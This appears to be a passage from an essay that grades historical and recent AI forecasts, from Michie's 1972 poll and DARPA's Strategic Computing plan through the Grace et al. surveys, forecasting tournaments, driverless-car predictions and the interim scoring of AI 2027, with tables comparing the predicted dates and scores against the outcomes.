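Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. It asked, among other things, how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as percentages:

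| Expected wait from 1972 | Latest date | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 1992 | 27% |
| 20–50 years | 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who chose fifty years may have had an earlier date in mind. If the fifty-year answers stood for dates spread evenly between 20 and 50 years away, the median would be about 2014. No system had reached the adult human level by 2022, so most respondents were too optimistic, though by much less than Simon.

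Michie gave few details of the poll, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether he ran it himself. AI Impacts also states that almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, but the 27% in the first row contradicts this. About half of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

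Michie separated two stages that the famous forecasts treated as one. He thought a primitive but complete laboratory system, able to perceive, plan, recover from errors and learn from experience, was "not very far off", but he left open how long it would take to improve such a system to near-human performance.

#### Firschein's list of products

In a Delphi survey reported in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues asked AI experts when prototypes and commercial versions of hypothetical AI products would appear. They did not ask about general intelligence. Forty-one experts took part in three rounds. The team's 1974 article on the survey for engineers, in IEEE Spectrum, gives rounded dates for prototypes rather than exact medians.

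The outcomes below distinguish a limited version of each product from one that matches the team's full description.

| Product | Expected prototype | Limited version | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprints or face | Late 1970s | Police fingerprint systems, early 1980s | Face matching at about human accuracy, 2014 |
| Industrial robot with hand-eye coordination | About 1980 | General Motors robot that picked parts from a conveyor, about 1980 | Assembly in a wide variety of factories, still limited in the 2020s |
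| Diagnostic system that takes data directly from patients | About 1980 | Programs that used data entered by doctors, 1970s | 2020s |
| Game player that learns a new game as a person would | By 1980 | Programs given the rules in a formal language, 2005 | 2020s |
| Tutor nearly as good as a human teacher | Early 1980s | Tutors for single subjects, such as programming, 1980s | 2020s |
| Typewriter that takes dictation at normal speed as accurately as a typist | Mid-1980s | Dictation software for continuous speech, 1997 | About 2016 |

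For four of the six products, a limited version appeared by the expected date or within a few years of it. The full versions came roughly 30 to 45 years late. The experts may have had something modest in mind when they gave a date for a "prototype", but the descriptions specified the performance. The typewriter, for instance, had to match a human typist's error rate. Counting only full versions can turn a good record into a very poor one, and the "partly realised" category causes the same difficulty in the Japanese surveys.

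How the team framed the questions may also have encouraged early dates. At a separate workshop, the team asked participants to advise an imaginary company that had hired some of the best people in AI and was ready to choose its first products. The participants concluded that all the products illustrated in the article were feasible and likely within 15 years.

Firschein and his colleagues reported several weaknesses in their survey. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and experts who disagreed with the approach tended to reply half-heartedly. Most respondents rated themselves "moderately expert", so the team could not easily give more weight to those who knew the most. The team also warned that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future and underestimate what is possible in the longer term, which is consistent with what happened to the products.

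### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

In 1983, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan that works as a staged table. The top layer has three military applications, the middle layer has the abilities they would need, such as vision and speech recognition, and the bottom layer has new chips and parallel computers. DARPA wanted about $600 million for the first five years and spent roughly $1 billion over the decade.

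| Application | Staged goals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle for the Army | Follow a road at up to 10 km/h in 1985, avoid obstacles in 1986, then cross open country and drive longer mixed routes by about 1990 | About 3 km/h in the first demonstration in 1985; 10 km/h in 1986; obstacle avoidance and a short cross-country run in 1987; DARPA then ended the project |
| Assistant for fighter pilots | Increasingly capable demonstrations in simulators, leading to a system for combat aircraft | Working simulator versions by the early 1990s, but none in service on a combat aircraft |
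| Battle management for the Navy | Programs that track the state of a fleet, predict events and help to plan operations | Pacific Fleet staff used a program to find replacements for unavailable ships in the late 1980s; the broader system did not follow |

The nearest goals were about right. The vehicle reached its first target speed and avoided obstacles about a year late. The later goals were much too ambitious. Long cross-country driving can reasonably be dated to 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA. That was about 15 years late, and the race was easier than the original goal in one respect, because satellite navigation guided the vehicles along a marked route.

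DARPA's plan was partly a way to get money. Japan had announced its own ten-year project to build intelligent computers in 1981, and American officials feared falling behind. Robert Kahn, who led computing research at DARPA, wanted to build up general technology. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on military applications with dated demonstrations, which would be easier to sell to Congress. The dates were therefore what DARPA promised to attempt with the funding it requested, and may have been earlier than its researchers privately expected.

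DARPA also cut AI funding in the late 1980s, so nobody can know when the original teams would have reached the later goals. The cancellations are still some evidence that the goals were too ambitious, because managers were more likely to end projects that had disappointed them. The battle-management work survived best where its users needed a narrow tool.

### Forecasting hardware and forecasting programs

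The programme's parallel computers made steadier progress than its applications, and individual scientists' predictions show the same difference between hardware and applications. Anyone forecasting what programs will do has to extend the hardware trend, but also estimate how much computing power the programs need and how long people will take to work out how to write them.

Turing made all three kinds of estimate. He thought a computer would need about a billion bits of storage to play the imitation game, and an ordinary personal computer had that much by about 2000. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, and that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He calculated that sixty people, each writing about 1,000 digits of program a day as he did, could finish the job in fifty years. He hoped to save time by writing a simpler program that could learn as a child does.

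Turing was right that machines would succeed by learning, and his forecast of available storage was sound, but he underestimated how much storage the task would require. In the 2025 tests, interrogators also chose Meta's Llama 3.1 as the human 56% of the time. That model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, roughly 6,500 times Turing's figure of one billion.

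Minsky also underestimated the hardware needed. In 1961, he said the IBM 704, a 1954 computer, could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas with only more memory, though he doubted it. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

#### Moravec's estimates

Hans Moravec, whose robot timeline gave each generation its own decade, argued that AI researchers had far too little computing power. He estimated how much they would need by comparing the brain with the retina, whose work engineers could partly reproduce. The calculation he published in 1998 had three steps:

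1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a computer needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions a second.
2. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina's processing tissue.
3. If the rest of the brain works as efficiently as the retina, matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

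Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had used a smaller multiple and arrived at 10 trillion. The hardware dates he derived from these figures were good, and some were too cautious:

| Forecast | Computing power | Price | Forecast date | Approximate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10 trillion calculations a second | $10 million | 2010 | 2003: a university cluster costing about $5 million |
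| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | 2030 | 2020: a $499 games console |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Cheap machines | 2020s | 2025: a $2,000 graphics card |

These comparisons are rough because the outcomes are for arithmetic on suitable tasks, while Moravec meant a more general measure, and a games console can't run every program at its top speed. Even so, an error of a few years is small for forecasts made 20 to 40 years ahead.

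The 2003 cluster reached the computing power that Moravec estimated in 1988 for the whole brain, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. Moravec may also have underestimated the brain, since his method assumes the whole brain works like the retina. Timeline tables should therefore list cheap machines with the power of a brain and human-level AI as separate milestones, each with its own date.

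The two dates also differ because developing a program can take far more computing than running it. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Moravec's brain-sized computer, performing 100 trillion operations a second, would have needed about a century to do the same.

Moravec's broader argument, that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware, still has some support. The learning systems of the 2010s and 2020s depended on enormous increases in computing, and Deep Blue won at chess largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no computer could have done in 1967. But many early researchers had thought that mastering chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, and Deep Blue's search did not reveal them.

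### General optimism or memorable failures?

The famous predictions distort our picture of early opinion, because sceptics had less reason to publish a date. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contain no estimate of when human-level AI would arrive. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected the next ten or twenty years to bring remarkable advances in some kinds of AI program, but nothing spectacular from simulated networks of neurons.

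Others were more openly sceptical. When Minsky offered in 1961 to bet that a computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the whole approach to AI in a 1965 RAND report, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who remembered laughing at Simon's chess forecast because he knew too much about chess, though people tend to remember doubts that proved justified.

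Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about human-level AI between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which apply rules from human specialists to narrow problems. He found only three forecasts of human-level AI published from 1971 to 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three were based on trends in computing power. In 1984, at the height of the boom, senior researchers publicly warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high. The collapse that followed is evidence of excessive hopes for a commercial technology, but not of another round of failed AGI dates.

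The collections that researchers use to study AI forecasts are biased. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 timeline predictions and found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a closely related collection. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists and 23 from one series of interviews. The people who assembled the collection had ties to the futurists, and he thinks that searching other networks might have turned up quite different forecasts. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

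Michie's poll is better evidence of what specialists in general believed, because it includes people who would never have published a prediction. Grace counts 63 answers in it, compared with 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the main collection. She also notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. In the poll, 42% expected to wait more than fifty years, only two years after the *Life* article had reported that many researchers expected to wait about 15. Yet 59% gave dates that passed without human-level AI, so the field was too optimistic, though less so than the famous quotations suggest.

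This is easier to see now than it was at the time. Muehlhauser thinks that he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours studying the field in the 1950s or 1960s, but that after more than 40 hours his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce.

Forecasts that turned out too cautious get less attention. Ray Kurzweil, for example, expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Predictions about the board game Go were much less accurate. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the game. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, suggested it would take perhaps ten years to beat a top professional. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

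## How forecasts of AI milestones made since 2016 turned out

Since 2016, AI researchers and professional forecasters have mostly expected progress in mathematics, writing and programming to come later than it did. Many forecasts about computer games and driverless cars gave dates that were too early. In the best-known survey of the period, these opposite errors cancelled out in the overall count.

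### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) began the survey for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. They asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Between 24 and 52 people answered each question.

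A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get AI to do it in less than a year. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years, which tended to produce later dates. The milestones are separate predictions, but sorting them by date produces a staged table, as it did for Gordon and Helmer's events.

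### The score in early 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the answers from respondents who had been asked to name years. He compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, with the probabilities for five and a half years after it. He used the earlier date because "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year to do the work. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine milestones by then, and judged that AI had reached ten. Several of his verdicts were debatable, so he gave a 90% range of 7 to 15.

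Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, on which lower is better. He rounded each probability down to the nearest figure the experts had given, and treated anything below 10% as 10%. His verdicts then give this calculation:

| Probability used | Milestones | Reached | Penalty if reached | Penalty if not reached | Total penalty |
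|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | | | 6.80 |

The experts' total penalty was 6.80, which divided by 32 gives a score of 0.21. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. Six milestones that AI reached unexpectedly early account for about 70% of the experts' penalty.

Levermore considered this a fairly good result. He also tested how the experts would have scored if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. The scores worsened to 0.27 and 0.29, which suggests that the experts judged the overall pace about right. But a forecaster who gave every milestone a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22. On this measure, the experts' separate dates added almost nothing to a good estimate of how many milestones would be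 met.

The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that published it, notes that the score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 after Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, one on the video game StarCraft and one on explaining an AI's moves in games. The second accounts for the whole change, because the StarCraft forecast was 50%, which gets the same penalty whether or not the event happens.

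Levermore thought that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Drawing a straight line between the experts' stated probabilities gives each milestone an approximate chance of arriving within five and a half years. Adding up those chances for each kind of task shows how large the differences were:

| Kind of task | Milestones | Number expected | Number reached |
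|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, writing and programming | 7 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Controlling robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| All others, including speech, images, translation and mathematics | 15 | 2.9 | 3 |

The good total was therefore partly luck. There is little evidence on robots, because the experts had expected less than one of the robot milestones by then.

Strict grading and reduced effort may exaggerate the shortfall in games. In 2020 Google DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set, but Levermore counted the milestone, which covers "all Atari games", as unreached. Leading laboratories also moved much of their attention from games to language models, so some game milestones may have been feasible without anyone attempting them. The survey's definition counts feasible milestones as reached, even if nobody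 has attempted them, but a grader can only look for public results.

### The same forecasts in late 2026

By late 2026, the median dates of 28 of the 32 milestones had passed, compared with nine when Levermore scored the survey. The table below covers eight milestones whose outcomes are fairly clear. It uses the same group of answers as Levermore, and most of the outcomes up to 2023 follow *Through a Glass Darkly*, in which Alexander graded the survey with the help of three judges.

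| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Outcome | Signed timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 0 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 | −5 |
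| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2025 | −26 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2026, on a generous reading | −40 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 | More than +3 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2024 | More than +2 |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The best human score that year was 90.

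The theorem milestone is harder to judge because it requires AI to work "routinely and autonomously" and to devise the theorems as well as prove them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that by August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked results. But those were existing questions, and several people told the blog's author that AI could not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper unaided. A strict grader could leave this milestone open, and its signed timing error would then be unknown.

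Whether other milestones have been met depends on their wording. The median forecast in 2016 was that AI would produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 by 2026. An AI-generated country song topped a Billboard chart in November 2025, but that chart counted only digital sales of country songs, so topping it takes far fewer buyers than reaching the Top 40.

### How the dates moved in 2022 and 2023

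Grace's team asked about the same 32 milestones again in the summer of 2022, and Alexander compared the answers with those from 2016. The median change was a delay of three years. This is about halfway between no change, expected if respondents had kept the same calendar years in mind, and a six-year delay, expected if they had still thought of a task as "about ten years away". The largest changes were to earlier dates, with the Putnam moving from 2051 to 2027 and publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037.

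The 2022 respondents did badly at forecasting events that were only months away. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, less than four months after the survey closed. Alexander's judges decided that it met five of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. They expected the poker milestone in 2027, although Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals, had reached it in 2019.

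Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 respondents had expected and none that came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving that early, which is strong evidence that they were too cautious. The lack of late milestones is not evidence of this, because none could have been late yet. The earliest median date in the survey was 2024, which had not passed when Alexander wrote. Censoring also hid late arrivals in the RAND panels' record of completed events.

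*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year earlier.

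However, 15 of the 18 task forecasts that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared in the fuller journal version of the paper had moved later since 2016. The forecast dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants had also moved later. The change was not steady, since Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* that researchers in 2019 expected several near-term milestones sooner than those in 2016 had.

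### The forecast for a famous unsolved problem

The 2023 survey added a harder mathematical milestone, in which AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one "without more input from humans". Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2050, the latest date for any of the survey's 39 tasks. They expected AI to prove publishable theorems by 2045 and to research and write a good machine-learning paper by 2042.

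In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. Whether the proof meets the survey's definition depends on how much people guided the work. If it does, the event took roughly three years instead of 27, so the signed timing error is −24 years and the elapsed-time ratio is about 0.11. Even if it doesn't, the 2050 date will be accurate only if AI takes more than twenty further years to solve such a problem unaided.

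A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance of a much earlier arrival, so one surprise would not prove that the respondents were badly calibrated. Their forecast looks worse because AI's progress in mathematics also surprised other groups, including people chosen for their forecasting skill.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament. The term "superforecasters" comes from Philip Tetlock's research and means people with an exceptional record of accuracy on short-term questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

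Four of those questions concerned AI performance. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
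| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Olympiad forecast is the clearest failure because AI either reached the gold standard by that date or did not. The experts' Brier score on this question was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The benchmark forecasts are harder to judge because a test has many possible scores, and even a sensible forecaster may give a low probability to the one that occurs. But the institute found that the actual scores were well above what participants had anticipated.

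The four results also share a cause, rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated it would probably have missed several at once. The table is therefore good evidence that both groups underestimated language models, but weaker evidence that superforecasters are generally worse than experts at predicting AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

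Neither group's typical member beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than their individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

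People who already expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts of test scores. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 took part. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
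|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
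| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five tests on which AI did worse than the median forecast. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 71.7% around the time of the survey, so the forecast required a gain of another 16 percentage points, but AI gained nine. The models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve slightly more than all of them combined to meet the forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* records that *AI 2027* also overestimated progress.

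The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the companies' combined annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew nearly fivefold in a year. Many respondents had assumed it would double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

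Scored forecasts for 2026 suggest that AI is still advancing faster than predicted on tasks done entirely on a computer. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public about the 80% "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes successfully 80% of the time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year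 left.

Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would achieve by the end of the year. It gave five tasks about an 80% chance each and five harder ones about a 20% chance each, which implied about five successes in total. By mid-August, AI had clearly achieved two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, where several systems earned perfect scores. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game. It had also arguably achieved one of the harder tasks, producing a result worthy of a top mathematics journal.

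The author judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Four successes in seven and a half months is a somewhat faster pace than five in a year, but ten loosely defined predictions are too few and too vague to establish a precise rate. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while practical organisation was roughly on schedule. The author could not confirm that any AI had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, and was confident that none had organised a wedding that way.

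The annual State of AI Report's forecasting record looks less favourable to AI. The report has graded 69 of its year-ahead forecasts, made between 2018 and 2025, and lists 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. But when a prediction that something will happen within a year is wrong, it is usually because the event didn't happen in time. Such forecasts can therefore show excessive optimism, but not how many unexpected events came early.

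### Driverless cars

Companies made some of the boldest forecasts about driverless cars in 2016:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date; an owner reported a supervised coast-to-coast trip in late 2025 |
| Ford | Large numbers of its cars, built without steering wheels, carry passengers in a ride service | 2021 | Ford abandoned the plan and stopped funding its driverless-car partner in 2022 |
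| John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Human drivers still provide most of them |

These predictions were partly plans and advertisements from companies that had investors and customers to impress, so they are poor evidence of what engineers privately believed. But Musk and Zimmer said what they expected to happen, so a grader can fairly count their predictions as wrong.

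How accurate the driverless-car forecasts were depends heavily on whether the milestone is a first service or widespread use. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. This was before the 2021 date in Ford's plan, though the service was small and run by a different company. As of late 2026, Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities, and other companies run driverless taxis in China. The cars operate only within defined areas, and remote staff can help when one gets stuck. A forecast of a first public service in 2021 would have been about right, but a forecast that most ride-hailing would be driverless by then would have been at least five years too early.

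Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to outperform human truck drivers by 2027, meaning that it would do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. In 2025, the company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without relying on a human driver, but success on one route doesn't show that AI has met that standard, and the forecast date has not yet passed.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, thought such announcements were wildly optimistic. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He reviews it every New Year's Day and intends to continue until 2050.

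Some of Brooks's predictions give a date by which the event should have happened. Many have only a "no earlier than" date, and others are labeled "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon, so it remains correct even if the event never happens. A good record on such predictions shows that Brooks was right to reject earlier dates, but not that he knew when the events would occur.

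Predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are more informative. Brooks expected people to travel into orbit on an American rocket again between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX launched two astronauts in May 2020. He also expected a widely recognised "next big thing" in AI, beyond the deep learning of the time, between 2023 and 2027. In his review of 2023, he counted large language models such as ChatGPT as that next big thing. This is more debatable, since these models are themselves a form of deep learning.

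Companies were too optimistic about how fast driverless cars would spread, but Brooks may have been too cautious about driverless taxis. He predicted that no service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area, before 2032. On a generous reading, Waymo was doing this by June 2024, when it opened its San Francisco service to everyone, about eight years before his earliest date. A stricter grader could object that the cars don't stop at exactly the point requested, or that they rely on remote help, which Brooks has often emphasised.

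### Does the direction of error depend on the kind of milestone?

The evidence suggests that forecasts tended to be too late for digital milestones and too early for physical ones, with several exceptions. Forecasters repeatedly predicted dates that were too late for mathematics and for tasks involving text or code. The driverless-car companies predicted mass use too early. Participants in the 2022 tournament, who were surprised by AI's mathematical ability, overestimated green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50–4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did.

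A likely explanation is that digital systems are quicker to test and copy. A laboratory can check millions of answers to mathematics problems automatically and deliver an improved model to all its users at once. A driverless-taxi company has to buy vehicles, satisfy regulators and handle rare dangerous situations in each new city.

Businesses and consumers paid for AI much sooner than even the optimistic AI Digest respondents expected. This revenue result rules out a simpler division, in which AI's abilities arrive early but its economic effects arrive late. Adoption of software that people can use through existing computers seems to follow the pattern of digital milestones more than that of physical ones.

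Many game milestones came later than expected, even though games are digital. The timing also depends on how much laboratories want to solve a problem. Mathematics and programming attracted enormous investment, but almost nobody stood to profit from an AI that could beat people at Angry Birds.

Some of the difference also comes from how people made the forecasts. Academic researchers answering anonymously had less reason to promise early results than car companies did. The 2016 forecasts for mathematics could be decades too late only because the predicted dates were so distant. Several robot milestones are still unresolved or hard to judge.

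The choice of milestones also favours AI. Planned Obsolescence points out that forecasters choose tasks partly because they are easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A contest problem has a definite answer that a developer can use in training, while running a wedding requires judgement over months and has no agreed score. Early success on well-defined tests is therefore weaker evidence about work that has no such test.

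How this record applies to a table that ends in AGI depends on how the table defines AGI. If AGI means doing intellectual work, most of the steps towards it are digital tasks, which AI has recently done sooner than forecasters expected. The surveys by Grace's team instead asked about "every task", which includes physical work such as installing electrical wiring in a house. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to be able to do that wiring in 17 years, and we can infer little from their record on mathematics about whether that forecast is also too late.

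## Grading an AGI table before all its dates have passed

Every stage in *AI 2027* has a date in 2027, so nobody can yet score its table the way graders scored the RAND and Japanese forecasts. But the scenario gives figures for 2025 and 2026, such as test scores, company revenue and computing power. Its authors have compared those figures with what happened, worked out how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario, and used the result to adjust the later dates.

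The AI Futures Project's scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. Besides the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, it includes an automated coder in January 2027 and, in November, a superintelligent AI researcher vastly better than the best human one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had reason to expect a grade below 100%, because their medians were later than the scenario's dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested treating the scenario as one where AI advances faster than in about 80% of plausible futures. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, which allowed 57 to 68 months for a stage that OpenBrain reaches in 23 and implies an average pace of 34–40% of the scenario's.

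### From measurements to a pace

The team writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the team estimates how much faster or slower than forecast they are moving and adjusts its expectations. The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress as a fraction of the forecast speed. If a quantity takes ten months from publication to reach the level it was forecast to reach in six and a half, its pace multiplier is 6.5/10, or 65%.

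In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded 15 quantitative predictions. The table below gives the main results. The scores for valuation and uplift (how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research) come from a later discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
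| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | A path leading to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Close to that path | 104%, or 66% against the original graph |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% |
| Uplift | Steady growth from April 2025 | At the end of 2025, about what the authors had first assumed for April | 17% |
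| Computing power | Seven separate predictions | Mostly as forecast, with a possible shortfall in the largest training run | Mostly near 100% |

The task-length result has two scores because the curve on the graph published with the scenario was wrong. The same measurements are well behind that curve but slightly ahead of a typical path from the forecasters' model. A grader needs to know exactly what the forecast was before calculating a pace.

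The overall figure also depends on how the grader combines the scores. The team averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%, and summarised the result as roughly 65%. The individual scores for the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Much of the difference comes from computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 90%, for instance, the other eight would have averaged about 62%.

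The team preferred the category figure because computing power is only an input, and how capable AI will be with a given amount of it is more uncertain. That is reasonable, but the category figure gives uplift, which nobody can observe directly, as much weight as all seven computing predictions combined.

### The second grading

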